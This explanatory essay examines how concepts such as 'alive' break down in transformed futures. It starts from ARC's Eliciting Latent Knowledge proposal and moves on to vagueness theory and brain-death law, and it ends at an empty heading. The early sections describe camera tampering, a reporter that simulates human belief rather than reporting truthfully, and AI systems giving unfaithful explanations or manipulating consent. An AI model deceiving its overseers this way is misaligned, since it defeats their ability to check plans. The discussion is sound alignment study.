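# Breakdown of everyday human concepts in radically transformed futures

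## An AI that answers simple questions about possible futures

People can usually tell whether someone is alive, whether she is the same person who left home that morning, and whether she is making her own decisions. Words like "alive" and "same person" are easy to apply because humans have so far had similar bodies and lived in similar surroundings. Philosophers have long invented cases in which such words don't clearly apply, such as a brain that goes on thinking without a body or one mind copied into two, and engineers may one day produce some of these cases. A *transformed future* is a possible future in which technology has changed people or their surroundings so much that everyday words no longer clearly apply.

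Futures in which everyday concepts break down raise a practical problem for some proposals for making powerful AI safe. In these proposals, the AI forecasts what would follow from a plan and answers simple questions about the forecast, such as whether a given person is still alive and unharmed. People use the answers to decide on the plan, so the AI never has to judge whether a distant future is good. One detailed version is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. If a simple question has no answer in some future, the proposal seems to have a gap. *Eliciting latent knowledge* argues that the gap is harmless because of how the parts of the proposal work together.

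### The diamond and the camera

Christiano and colleagues start with a diamond in a building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and moving parts that can work together to stop a thief. The vault is too complicated for its owner to operate, so she trains an AI to do it. At the AI's core is a *predictor*, the part of an AI that forecasts what will happen if the AI carries out a plan. This predictor uses what the camera shows now and a possible sequence of actions to forecast what the camera will show afterwards. People say which forecasts they like. The AI then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage should please them most.

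The weakness of this setup is that it relies on footage. Some sequence of actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the resulting pictures would look just as good as pictures of an untouched diamond. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the search looks for footage that people approve of, and a strong enough search will find plans that produce such footage without protecting the diamond. More cameras help up to a point, but a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool all of them, and "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" objects to a situation in which an owner must keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from her own security system.

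If a plan ends with a tampered camera, the predictor can hardly forecast the footage correctly unless something inside it represents the tampering. This is *latent knowledge*, which an AI's internal model represents about the world but its outputs do not reveal. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* has no formal definition of "knowledge" and relies on examples where few people would dispute the word. It proposes adding a *reporter*, a second part that people train to answer human questions from the predictor's internal state. The owner can then ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the answer is "no", she can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would happen.

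### Two reporters with the same marks

The obvious way to train a reporter is to ask it about situations simple enough that people are sure of the answer, and hope that it still answers honestly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues explain why this may fail by describing two reporters that training could produce. A *direct translator* translates what the predictor represents into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person who saw the footage would believe.

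The simulator and the translator agree on the easy questions, because the person watching gets those right. They score the same in training and give different answers only later, when the tampering is good enough to fool the owner, which is the one situation she built the reporter for. If people sometimes give wrong answers in training, the simulator copies their mistakes and scores higher than the translator.

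The translator has to connect the predictor's model of the world to the person's. As a concrete case, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that both reason with a Bayes net, a web of variables with arrows showing which depends on which. The person has a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor may instead have a variable for each point in space, recording what is there. The two then differ in *ontology*, the kinds of things a mind or model takes the world to be made of. This difference hardly matters for the diamond, because a simple procedure can search the points for the diamond and check which of the person's options covers its location.

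The procedure works because "inside the SmartVault" picks out a fairly definite set of points. It is much less obvious that a similar procedure can determine, for every possible arrangement of matter, whether "she is alive" is true. Where no such procedure exists, an honest reporter can't answer the question any better than a dishonest one.

### Which questions the reporter has to answer

*Narrow elicitation* is therefore limited to getting honest answers to questions that people already understand and whose right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who knew the facts. It excludes teaching people new concepts and settling disputes about definitions. Important events may still happen that nobody can understand or even ask about.

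The restriction applies only to what the question is about, so the events behind the answer can be beyond human understanding. In the discussion under *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the work, Cotra imagines a robber with technology so novel that no explanation of it would help the owner. Whether the diamond has left the room still has a plain answer. Xu wants correct answers about the diamond however alien the world becomes. He suggests treating the lack of ambiguity as an empirical claim about diamonds. That seems right, though it leaves open whether a similar claim holds for people. Charlie Steiner, a commenter, was uneasy even about the diamond. He argued that what counts as "the same diamond" depends on the details of how humans model the world, and that a strong search may find exactly the cases where those details matter. ARC's side admitted that they have no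 precise definition of "no ambiguity". They judge training methods by looking for failures so plain that nobody would dispute them.

Suppose an AI is protecting a person, Ada, instead of a diamond, with instructions to keep her alive, safe and in control. The forecast footage for tomorrow shows her eating breakfast and looking well. Christiano and colleagues mostly want to know why she looks well. In the *ordinary causal history*, the familiar story of how something came to be as it is, Ada ate, slept and lived through the day, and a working camera recorded her. Rival histories end in the same footage. The camera might be pointing at a moving picture of Ada, at a machine in her shape, or at Ada herself with tiny computers driving some of her neurons. In each rival history, somebody had to work hard to make the result look normal. The reporter need not describe that work. Christiano and colleagues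 would even accept "it just happened by chance" as an answer, as long as the reporter does not present the ordinary history as true. They treat a chair rebuilt piece by piece and a strawberry made from scratch in the same way.

A narrow reporter can miss an intrusion into somebody's brain if the intrusion contradicts nothing the questioner believed. In one of their examples, Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain nudged a neuron. "Randomness" is an acceptable explanation, since Alice had no belief about how he chose that the machines could make false. But suppose Bob says that Paris is the capital of France because a device has taken over the part of his brain that would have remembered it. Alice believes he says it because he learned it in school, so a reporter that repeated her explanation would be unambiguously wrong.

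### From one safe day to the far future

Even a perfect AI of this kind could not tell Ada whether the world a thousand years from now is a good one. She might lack the concepts to understand the answer. One proposed solution is a form of *indirect normativity*, which means basing an AI's goals on what people would conclude after reflection, instead of giving it a list of goals. In outline, it has four steps.

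1. The AI keeps Ada safe, and she uses narrow questions to check that the people she sees in its forecasts really are as they appear.
2. Ada judges only the next day. If she has had her meals in one version of tomorrow and missed one in another, she can prefer the first without any theory of the good.
3. She delegates further judgment to the person she trusts most among those in the forecasts. Usually this is herself a day later, though she may choose someone else if she is about to die or thinks that the other person would decide more wisely. Her delegate then chooses a delegate, and so on. This is the *delegation chain*.
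4. Hard questions about value wait for the later people in the chain, who have had time to learn and grow wiser.

In the authors' notation, Ada picks *H*₁ from all the candidates in all the futures that the AI is considering, *H*₁ picks *H*₂ from the same range of futures, and the process runs for a long time until it reaches a final delegate, *H*-limit. The AI then chooses today's action by predicting how much *H*-limit would like it. Nobody waits for the chain to unfold. Since *H*₁ lives in the future, the AI has to predict her choice, and then the choice of the person she would choose. (This is the version for a deterministic world. In the real one each person would be choosing among probability distributions over delegates, which raises questions about how to combine their preferences.)

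Christiano and colleagues argue that the AI needs almost no detail about what distant people will want. It can keep everyone safe, acquire resources and influence that would be useful for many purposes, and let those people decide how to use them. An unaligned AI gathering resources for future copies of itself would have to reason in much the same way, so they hope an aligned AI of equal ability could do so too.

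The authors state three assumptions. Keeping people safe and fairly happy has to be relatively easy, even while the AI pursues complicated plans to gain influence. People have to accept a future in which AI systems take care of the basics but mostly wait for instructions on the large questions. And both the AI and the people have to reason about their situation at least as well as the authors do. Small errors could still accumulate along the chain. The authors acknowledge this, but reply that people already run the same risk in ordinary life, because their choices today shape who they will be tomorrow.

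### If it is unclear whether Ada is alive

Each link in the chain depends on a person being safe at the end of that day, and the chain is supposed to run long enough for technology to alter human bodies and brains. "Is Ada alive?" might therefore have no clear answer on some days, and narrow elicitation comes with no guarantee about such questions.

Christiano and colleagues reply that the AI does not need to answer ambiguous cases correctly. They argue that if the world is going in a good direction, finding out whether people are safe does not involve borderline cases or unfamiliar concepts, and that once it is ambiguous whether people are alive, healthy or happy, "something has already gone wrong".

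The thought is easy to sympathise with. A guard who cannot tell whether the object on the pedestal still counts as a diamond can see that something went wrong without settling that question. Xu gives a further reason in his comments under *ARC's first technical report*. He expects that the world may become strange faster than people can follow, and he wants narrow answers to give the AI an incentive to keep people's immediate surroundings understandable while they think. Strange things could then happen far away while nothing ambiguous happened to Ada.

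If the claim is true, nobody has to settle what makes someone the same person, or teach an AI the answer, because people can reject any plan that leads to a case where the answer matters. But the claim is about every good future, so one good future with an unclear case would be a counterexample.

The paper presents all this as a hope and does not try to prove it. It says that narrow elicitation "might be sufficient" and that there is "a good chance" it is, and it describes its account of the delegation chain as neither fully precise nor necessarily desirable. It also argues that narrow questions are the sensible place to start even if safety turns out to demand more, and it advises most readers to focus on that reason for working on them. The narrow problem would therefore still be worth working on if solving it turned out not to be enough.

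### The state of the research in 2026

The problem remains open, and recent work has mostly neither strengthened nor weakened the claim about ambiguity. In June Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, restated the problem with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what affects what, what an agent can observe when it decides, and what earns it reward. They proved that a training method may produce a simulator of the evaluator instead of an honest agent if it relies on feedback about behaviour and does not favour any agent over an equally capable one. This can happen even when all the feedback in training is correct, as long as the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside training. Their model assumes that the developers and the AI share one set of variables and that each question refers to exactly one of them, so it excludes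 cases where a human word matches nothing definite in the AI's model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has turned to the more specific goal of estimating what a neural network will do by analysing its internal workings, and doing so better than one could by running it on random inputs. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) set out this goal in *Competing with sampling*. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, reported success for wide networks with random weights, before any training, and expects trained networks to be much harder. Christiano has come back to lead ARC, and in *returning to arc* (2026) he gives it roughly a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. Michael Winer, speaking only for himself in ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, still finds the idea of keeping a person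 safe and leaving hard questions to her future self the most plausible form of indirect normativity. He calls the question of what to align an AI to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. The nearest thing to a working reporter may be from Anthropic, where Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models to turn another model's internal activations into readable text, though the training does not directly reward the text for being faithful.

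### What may happen to Ada

At first the AI can easily answer every question about Ada. Then any of several things may happen to her. Her brain may stop working for good while machines keep her heart beating, or technicians may preserve it in the hope of reviving her. An *upload*, a computer process that reproduces the workings of her particular brain, may start running and give her name when asked who it is. Small devices may replace all her neurons, one at a time, over some years. Two computers may run her mind at once, and the two Adas may later merge into one. An implant may improve her judgment and also change what she wants, or she may come to rely on a machine whose advice she never rejects. She may live among objects, or in a body, built from scratch out of matter that behaves in unfamiliar ways. And she may ask for one of these changes herself, after thinking about it for years,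 which makes it harder to say what has gone wrong.

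## How an ordinary word stops giving an answer

After some of the changes that may happen to Ada, her friends might not know whether to call her alive. They might lack information about her, or they might have all the information they want and still be unsure whether the word "alive" applies. The difference matters for narrow elicitation because a reporter can supply missing information, but more information doesn't help if the uncertainty is about whether the word applies.

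A case is a *clear case* of a word's use if competent speakers who know all the facts agree on whether the word applies, and a *borderline case* if such speakers do not agree.

### Four reasons for not knowing what to say

A question can go unanswered because people don't know a fact, even when its words are clear. *Vagueness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of some murder inquiries that used to stall because the suspect had an identical twin. Nobody thought "murderer" was an unclear word, and some of these cases became solvable once detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. Ignorance is easy to mistake for an unclear word. Anyone can find where a snake's tail begins by following its body down from the rib cage, even though the question sounds as if it has no answer.

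Some words are instead vague along a scale. Picasso was bald and the Count of Monte Cristo was not, but as Varzi (2003) points out in *Vagueness*, nothing in the way people use "bald" picks out an exact number of hairs as the cutoff, so counting the hairs on a borderline head doesn't settle whether the person is bald. Vagueness also produces the sorites paradox (from the Greek word for a heap). A one-day-old human is a child, and anyone who is a child on one day is surely still a child the next. Applying that step 36,499 times leads to the conclusion that a person almost a hundred years old is a child.

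A word may also have several criteria that used to agree and now conflict. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) discusses Simon Blackburn's example of "mother". People could once assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child, and usually that she raised it. With egg donation and surrogacy, these can be three different women. Each criterion then clearly picks out a different woman, unlike the case of a balding man, who falls partway along a scale.

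Finally, a background assumption can fail. Ludwig Wittgenstein remarks in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that weighing a lump of cheese to set its price would lose its point if such lumps often grew or shrank for no obvious reason. The scales might still work, and the grocer might still read them correctly. But selling cheese by weight relies on the cheese weighing about the same when the customer gets it home, an assumption so general that hardly anyone mentions it.

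All four can happen to Ada. If doctors find no activity in her brain, they may only need a better instrument. If devices replace her neurons one at a time, the change is gradual, with no obvious place to draw a line. An upload has her memories but not her body, so criteria that used to agree now conflict. And any question about what Ada wants assumes there is only one Ada.

### Words made for normal cases

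The philosopher Friedrich Waismann's "Verifiability" (1945) gives the best-known account of how a precise word can leave a case undecided. He imagines saying that there is a cat next door, then going to check, stroking the animal and hearing it purr. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. He asks whether it was a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. He raises a similar question about a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. Waismann used the term *open texture* for the way a word can be precise for every case met so far and still leave unforeseen cases undecided. In Shapiro and Roberts's more exact definition, a word has open texture if there could be some object for which neither the established use of the word nor any fact outside language determines whether the word applies.

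Waismann thought more accurate rules could cure vagueness but not open texture. If "tall" is too vague for some purpose, people can agree to call a man tall when he measures at least 1.835 metres. Open texture remains because they can't write a rule for a case nobody has thought of.

One objection to the gold example goes back to Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke. Perhaps "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the samples people have called gold, and chemists discovered that nature when they found its atomic number. The strange radiation would then be something for science to investigate, rather than a problem with the word. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on whether nature has such ready-made divisions, but they point out that it is hard to say what makes a word one that is meant to follow them. They also note that people classify things for many purposes besides scientific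 ones. For example, cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, although botanists group them with oranges.

Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects that Waismann does not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The cat example does seem to mix them. A man who has stroked the cat can't be certain that it will never turn into a giant, but he is uncertain about the future, not about the meaning of "cat". Open texture begins only when the cat has become a giant and he still doesn't know what to call it. Ben-Yami traces open texture to Wittgenstein and prefers Wittgenstein's version.

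Wittgenstein imagines someone who goes to fetch a chair and sees it vanish, so he decides that it was an illusion. A moment later he can see and touch it again, so perhaps the disappearance was the illusion. Then it vanishes a second time. Wittgenstein asks whether anyone has rules for using the word "chair" in such a case, and whether anyone misses them. Elsewhere he writes that the use of a word is clearly prescribed "only in normal cases", and that the more abnormal the case, the more doubtful it becomes what to say. He doesn't regard the missing rules as a defect, since people get along well with "chair" as it is. Still, centuries of trouble-free use are weak evidence that a word will work when circumstances change, because the word was never tested in those circumstances.

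Willard Van Orman Quine made a similar argument against philosophers who try to learn what a person is by imagining brain transplants and duplicating machines. In a 1972 review of a book on identity, he doubted that words have any "logical force beyond what our past needs have invested them with". On this view, if nobody has ever needed "same person" to cover a duplicating machine, the meaning of the phrase doesn't determine whether the duplicate is the same person as the original.

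Derek Parfit, who relied heavily on such machines, quotes the remark in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters* and replies that Quine's criticism might be fair if people had no reaction to these cases. But most people react strongly, he argues, and their beliefs are about themselves, not about words. In a reply to another critic, Parfit (1987) conceded that if someone imagines away the natural facts that a concept presupposes, "our concepts may simply fail to apply". The two positions are compatible. Ada may be sure that she would not survive uploading. Her certainty is evidence of what she believes and fears, but it doesn't show that the word "survive" had a settled meaning for uploads all along.

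### Several meanings that fit equally well

*Criteria of personal identity and the limits of conceptual analysis* (Sider 2001) offers an explanation, missing from Quine's remark, of how past use can leave a new case open even when people have used a word millions of times. On Sider's view, a word means whichever candidate meaning has the best combination of fit with the way people use the word and what he calls eligibility. A candidate is more eligible the more natural the category it picks out. Eligibility explains how people can misuse their own words. A community that has never learned to tell gold from fool's gold will sometimes call fool's gold "gold". Its word still means gold, because gold is a much more natural category than gold-or-fool's-gold and fits nearly all of what these people say.

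If two candidate meanings fit how people use a word equally well and are equally natural, and no third candidate does better, then nothing makes the word mean one instead of the other. Sider thinks this is true of talk about a person continuing to exist, which could mean that the body continues or that the mind does. A dead man's family will say "Grandpa is gone", and also "There's Grandpa, there in the casket". When pressed to choose, they tend to answer that in a sense it is Grandpa and in a sense it isn't. Sider rejects a combined meaning, on which a person continues if either the body or the mind does. In one frame of mind, people are sure that the mind alone would not be the person, and in another they are just as sure that the body alone would not be.

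Sider holds the claim about use only tentatively, since some future thought experiment might decisively favour one candidate. The argument also requires both candidates to exist. If each person has a single soul, the word may have only one candidate meaning, and the question would then have an answer even if no one could find it. Sider also does not think that endless disagreement proves there is no answer. Cosmologists might argue forever about whether the universe will eventually collapse, but it would still either collapse or not.

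### The view that there is always a boundary

*Epistemicists* deny that vague words leave anything undecided. According to the survey article *Vagueness*, written for the *Routledge Companion to Philosophy of Language*, they think vagueness is mainly people's ignorance of the sharp boundaries of their terms. The best-known defender is the philosopher Timothy Williamson.

Epistemicists argue mainly from logic. The reasoning about childhood starts from a truth and ends in an absurdity, so the step it repeats must be false somewhere. In standard logic, this means there is a last day on which a person is a child. Epistemicists accept this, and Williamson has an explanation of why nobody can find that day. A person knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong about it. If people had used the word "child" slightly differently, the boundary would have been a day earlier or later,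 and nobody would have noticed. So anyone who named the right day would be right by luck.

The view doesn't convincingly explain what puts the boundary on that day. Wittgenstein wrote of the word "game" that people do not know its boundaries "because none have been drawn". A hidden boundary is believable for "gold", because chemistry may supply one, but much harder to believe for "child", because thousands of slightly different boundaries seem about equally natural.

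Designers of a reporter don't need to settle this dispute, because both sides expect well-informed speakers to disagree about some cases, and the definition of a borderline case requires nothing more. The dispute matters more for Ada. If the epistemicists are right about "alive", uploading might kill her, and nobody could ever find out whether it had. If they are wrong, there may be no fact about whether it killed her. Either way, she should not be sure that she would live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a ferry passenger who learns that the ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy". The passenger no longer knows that it is seaworthy and should stop believing that it is.

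### Sharpening the word "alive"

Someone who thinks that no boundary exists still has to say whether sentences about borderline cases are true. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, lists supervaluationism among the most popular theories, and the philosopher Kit Fine gave it its classic form in 1975. In this theory, a *sharpening* is one permissible way of making an unclear word precise. A sentence is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and undecided otherwise.

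Suppose "alive" can acceptably be made precise in four ways, each of which makes a single test decisive: a heartbeat, brain activity, a continuing body, or continuing memory and character. Today Ada passes all four tests. If she dies and is cremated, she fails all four. In another future, a scanner destroys her brain while recording it, her body is cremated, and an upload with her memories and character starts running.

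| Test that decides whether Ada is alive | Today | Cremation, no upload | Cremation, upload running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | True | False | False |
| Brain activity | True | False | False |
| Continuing body | True | False | False |
| Continuing memory and character | True | False | True |
| **"Ada is alive"** | **True** | **False** | **Undecided** |

After the upload, she fails three of the four tests, but under the theory, the sentence isn't false as long as she is alive on at least one admissible sharpening. Combining the tests doesn't settle whether she is alive either, because she is if being alive means passing at least one test, but not if it means passing at least two.

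Supervaluationism is attractive because it preserves the familiar laws of logic. "Either Ada is alive or she is not" is true on every sharpening, and therefore true, although neither half is true on its own. The theory also offers a reply to the puzzle about childhood. Childhood has a last day on every sharpening, but the day differs between sharpenings. So "there is a last day of childhood" is true, but no sentence that names the day is true, which many people find hard to accept.

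For new technologies, the larger difficulty is deciding which sharpenings are admissible. A biologist might object that "alive" describes organisms and that memory and character were never tests of it. If she is right, the fourth row of the table disappears and "Ada is alive" is simply false after the upload. An engineer might reply that the upload passes the test of brain activity because the same pattern of activity is now running on a chip. "Admissible" can also have borderline cases. So the theory can classify sentences about Ada only after people agree on which readings of "alive" are admissible, and that may be most of what they disagree about.

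### Why tests come apart in extreme cases

The four tests give the same answer about Ada today because the things they test for have occurred together in almost everyone who has ever lived. Scott Alexander's essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) explains why even a strong correlation tends to break down at the extremes, a point he credits to an earlier post by a writer called Thrasymachus. People with strong arms tend to have a strong grip, but in the data he shows, the person with the strongest arm does not have the strongest grip.

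We can calculate the effect by putting both measures on a scale where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it (the usual measure of how widely people spread around the average). The correlation, *r*, is 1 when the two measures rise together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. If the relationship is linear, someone who scores *z* on one measure has an expected score of *rz* on the other, so the expected gap is *z* − *rz*, or (1 − *r*)*z*.

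Suppose arm strength and grip strength have a correlation of 0.9, which is very high. If both are normally distributed, about one person in 44 reaches *z* = 2 on arm strength. The expected grip strength at that score is 1.8, a gap of 0.2. About one person in a billion reaches *z* = 6, where the expected grip strength is 5.4 and the gap is 0.6. Individual grip scores vary around the expected score with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²), or about 0.44, however large *z* is. At *z* = 2 the gap is small compared with this variation, so about a third of people with that arm strength score at least as high on grip. At *z* = 6 only about one in twelve do.

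If "strong" has always meant something like a mixture of two qualities, nobody needs to say which one it means when comparing ordinary people. The choice matters when someone looks for the strongest person in the world. Charlie Steiner had a similar worry about powerful searches and the diamond.

But the formula works only if *r* stays the same, and a technology can change the correlation itself. A motorised glove could give even a person of average strength a very strong grip while leaving her arm as it was. The figure of 0.9 doesn't predict the size of that gap between grip and arm strength. Uploading is similar. Until someone builds an upload, memory never continues without a living body, so a formula based on past people can't show that it could.

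Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a related distinction between a shift in statistics and a concept that splits in two. Suppose an AI system learns to value "transparency" from people who take it to mean explaining one's reasoning clearly. Later the system becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that don't match how it actually reached its answers. The original training data don't show whether people wanted clear explanations or faithful ones. Spizzirri concludes that retraining on new data would not solve the problem, because people would still express their preferences in the old vocabulary. That seems too strong. Once people notice the difference, they can say which they care about and new data can record it, so the danger is greatest before anyone notices.

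### Keeping, extending or replacing a word

When it is unclear whether a word applies to a new case, people can keep the word as it is, extend it to the case or replace it. This choice falls under *conceptual engineering*, the branch of philosophy that tries to assess and improve concepts as well as describe them. Philosophers of technology call it *conceptual disruption* when a new technology unsettles a concept so much that people face this choice.

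Keeping "alive" as it is would mean using it for people with ordinary bodies and refusing to say whether an upload is alive. This avoids misusing the word, but it doesn't help a court decide whether Ada's heirs can inherit. People can also keep a word while the concept behind it changes. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, note that "atom" comes from a Greek word for "indivisible", and physicists kept using it after they learned to split atoms.

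*Concept extension* is a decision or inference about how an existing concept applies to a new kind of case. If "gold" follows a real division in nature, chemists can infer whether a strange new sample belongs. For "mother" there is probably nothing to discover, so people have to decide. Shapiro and Roberts think such cases are easy to remedy, because the community can rule one way or the other, or different groups can come to use the word in a wider or a narrower sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests judging a more precise meaning by how simple and fruitful it is and how much existing usage it preserves. But stipulating a meaning can leave the original question unanswered. For example, people may be puzzled about whether a surgeon who cuts one head off a two-headed man has decapitated him. Someone can stipulate that "decapitate" means "remove a head" and answer yes, but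 that answers a different question from the one that puzzled people.

Replacing a word means coining new ones, such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". In Ada's case, people could stop asking whether she is alive and ask separately about her heartbeat, her brain, her body and her memories. A reporter could probably answer most of these questions even after an upload. The new terms would still have some open texture, as Shapiro and Roberts warn. People would also have to work out what to do with the answers, because the laws, promises and grief they have attached to "alive" would not automatically apply to any of the four replacements. In Spizzirri's example about "consent", an AI system gets a user's explicit approval for everything it does, but only because it has cultivated a trust in her that makes her easy to assist. Having one term for explicit approval and another for a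 choice free of manipulation makes it easier to describe what happened to her, but somebody still has to decide which of the two the AI needs before it acts.

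## Alive: brain death, preserved brains and uploaded minds

Technology has already split one of the concepts in Ada's instructions. Until the middle of the twentieth century, nobody needed to decide whether a heartbeat or a working brain made a person alive, because the two normally stopped within minutes of each other. The brain needs the blood that the heart pumps, and the heart needs oxygen from breathing, which depends on signals from the brain stem. Mechanical ventilators then allowed hospitals to push air into a patient whose brain had stopped for good, while the heart, which sets its own rhythm, went on beating. If Ada had been that patient, a nurse could have felt her pulse while a neurologist found no sign of a working brain.

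### A definition for hospitals and courts

In 1968 a Harvard committee chaired by Henry Beecher proposed treating irreversible coma as death. The signs were no brain-stem reflexes, no breathing without a ventilator and a flat electroencephalogram (EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity). *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) recounts that the committee had mainly practical reasons, namely the burden on patients and families and the cost of their care. Doctors could take a dead patient off a ventilator, but they had no accepted way to do so for a living comatose patient, since the landmark ruling that let a surrogate make that decision came only in 1976. Transplant surgeons also wanted organs that had not gone long without oxygen, and a patient declared dead while their blood was still circulating could supply them.

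A court soon had to consider brain death. In May 1968 surgeons in Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man with a brain haemorrhage, about twenty hours after he arrived at the hospital. His family, who had not consented, sued for wrongful death. The surgeons won in 1972 on the ground that Tucker was already dead when they operated. By then Kansas had passed the first brain-death statute, at the request of a transplant programme.

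Nobody in these years had discovered what death is, and Beecher did not claim to have done so. He left the definition to philosophers and theologians and offered only criteria for applying it. The philosopher Richard Roelofs similarly separated the question of whether a brain-dead patient really is dead, as a square really is a rectangle, from the question of whether people should treat her as dead. He thought hospitals could answer the second question without answering the first.

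The Uniform Determination of Death Act (UDDA) took much the same approach. By 1980, state laws in America varied so much that a patient might be legally dead in one state and alive in another. Under the new model law, a person is dead after irreversibly losing either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". A presidential commission published the reasoning in 1981. It wanted a text that every state could accept, and the drafters deliberately did not explain how the two criteria were related. The commission also rejected the philosopher Robert Veatch's view that permanent loss of consciousness is enough for death. It doubted that doctors could test for this reliably and feared that such a large break with tradition would reduce support for the law.

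The neurologist James Bernat and two colleagues objected that a standard of death has to work in every case, "not merely the overwhelming number". Their rival statute defined all death as brain death and treated a stopped heart only as evidence of it. The commission's compromise, the UDDA, prevailed and is now law in 37 states.

### Patients who keep a brain function

The compromise did depend on one factual claim. According to *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on Clinton's history, the drafters believed that the brain keeps the body working as a whole, so the body must soon fail once the brain has. But some bodies have lasted for years with support. *Death pluralism* adds that integrated functions such as those of the hormone system can continue, and that a presidential council rejected the old claim about the brain in 2008. The council kept brain death but gave a new reason for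 it, which suggests that the old claim was probably not the main reason people accepted brain death.

The best-known case is Jahi McMath, a 13-year-old girl whom California doctors declared dead in December 2013. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law allows religious objections to brain death. She counted as a living patient there until 2018, and went through puberty during that time. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* reports the legal scholar Thaddeus Pope's view that her doctors followed the clinical standards correctly, but that the standards could not show what the law required for death.

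The dispute is mostly about the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. It controls the release of a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. Patients without this hormone pass litres of dilute urine, but many patients who meet the bedside criteria for brain death do not. Critics estimate that up to half of those who meet the criteria still regulate salt and water this way. The bedside examination covers coma, brain-stem reflexes and breathing. According to an essay in Scientific American, no country requires a test of hormone secretion. Under a literal reading of "all functions of the entire brain", some of these patients are legally alive.

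More measurements would show which patients have a working hypothalamus, but both sides could accept all the results and still disagree. Critics want the legal definition and the medical tests to match, whichever of them has to change. Defenders of current practice reply that hormone regulation is not the kind of brain function that makes someone alive. They would then have to explain why brain-stem reflexes do count, since these involve no more awareness than hormone regulation does.

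The Uniform Law Commission, which writes model laws for the states, tried to revise the 1980 act. Its drafting committee heard from more than 100 experts and advocates. The June 2023 draft, *Uniform Determination of Death Act (20__)*, offered "permanent" as an alternative to "irreversible". That autumn the commission paused the work indefinitely because it feared that views about death were too diverse for any revision to be widely adopted. Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, the committee's chair, vice chair and reporter, confirmed the pause in *By Statute or by Common Law?* (2024). The new facts had undermined the old compromise without producing another, and the wish for uniformity, which had helped get the law adopted in 1980, was now a reason not to change it.

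The old wording therefore still stands in 2026, alongside a 2023 clinical guideline. *New definition of brain death adopted*, a notice from Indiana's medical association (ISMA), calls that guideline the accepted medical standard. Some families now oppose the examination itself. Ma (2026), in *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to...*, reports that the parents of two-year-old Annelise Camp sued a Texas hospital to stop it from finding out whether she was brain-dead. They did not want a clear answer, because Texas law lets a hospital withdraw life support once it determines that a patient is brain-dead.

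### Restarting circulation after death

Doctors still declare most deaths by the older test, that circulation has stopped and stays stopped. The timing matters for organ donors. In *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death*, Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 42 experts from 18 countries, who agreed on a minimum wait of five minutes after life support ends and circulation stops. In a large monitored study, the longest pause before a heart restarted by itself was 4 minutes 20 seconds. The panel calls a loss of function "permanent" if the function won't come back by itself and nobody will bring it back. After five minutes, doctors know that the loss is permanent in this sense but not that it is irreversible, because the heart might still restart if somebody tried to restart it.

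In *normothermic regional perfusion*, surgeons attach a pump to a donor minutes after she is declared dead and send warm, oxygenated blood through the organs they hope to transplant. If death is the irreversible loss of circulation, the surgeons seem to have reversed hers. Procaccio and colleagues respond by defining death solely as the permanent absence of brain function. Under that definition, restoring circulation in the abdomen doesn't affect whether the donor is dead, provided that no blood reaches the brain.

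About five in six panel members had published on organ donation, and the definition the panel prefers permits a procedure that donation programmes value. That does not make the definition wrong, and Bernat, one of the paper's authors, has defended a brain-based definition since 1982. The panel agreed much less about which bedside tests doctors should use to apply the definition.

Keeping blood out of the brain is also a practical problem. In November 2025, OPTN's *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025), from the American transplant network, warned of verified but extremely rare cases in which blood had reached a donor's brain. A follow-up letter, HRSA's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion*, recommended cutting the vessels that lead to the head and leaving them open, so that no pressure can build up towards the brain. It also told teams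 not to use paralysing drugs, which could hide any return of breathing, and to hand the donor back to her own doctors at any sign of life. The network approved its first national policy on the procedure in November 2026. NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) reports that critics think the policy does little for safety and leaves the ethical objections unanswered. One long-standing objection is that the diagnosis of death relies on permanence, which the surgeons themselves guarantee by cutting off the brain's blood supply. An instrument can detect blood in a donor's brain, but that finding settles the matter only for people who already accept that death is about the brain.

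### The pig brains and the meaning of "irreversible"

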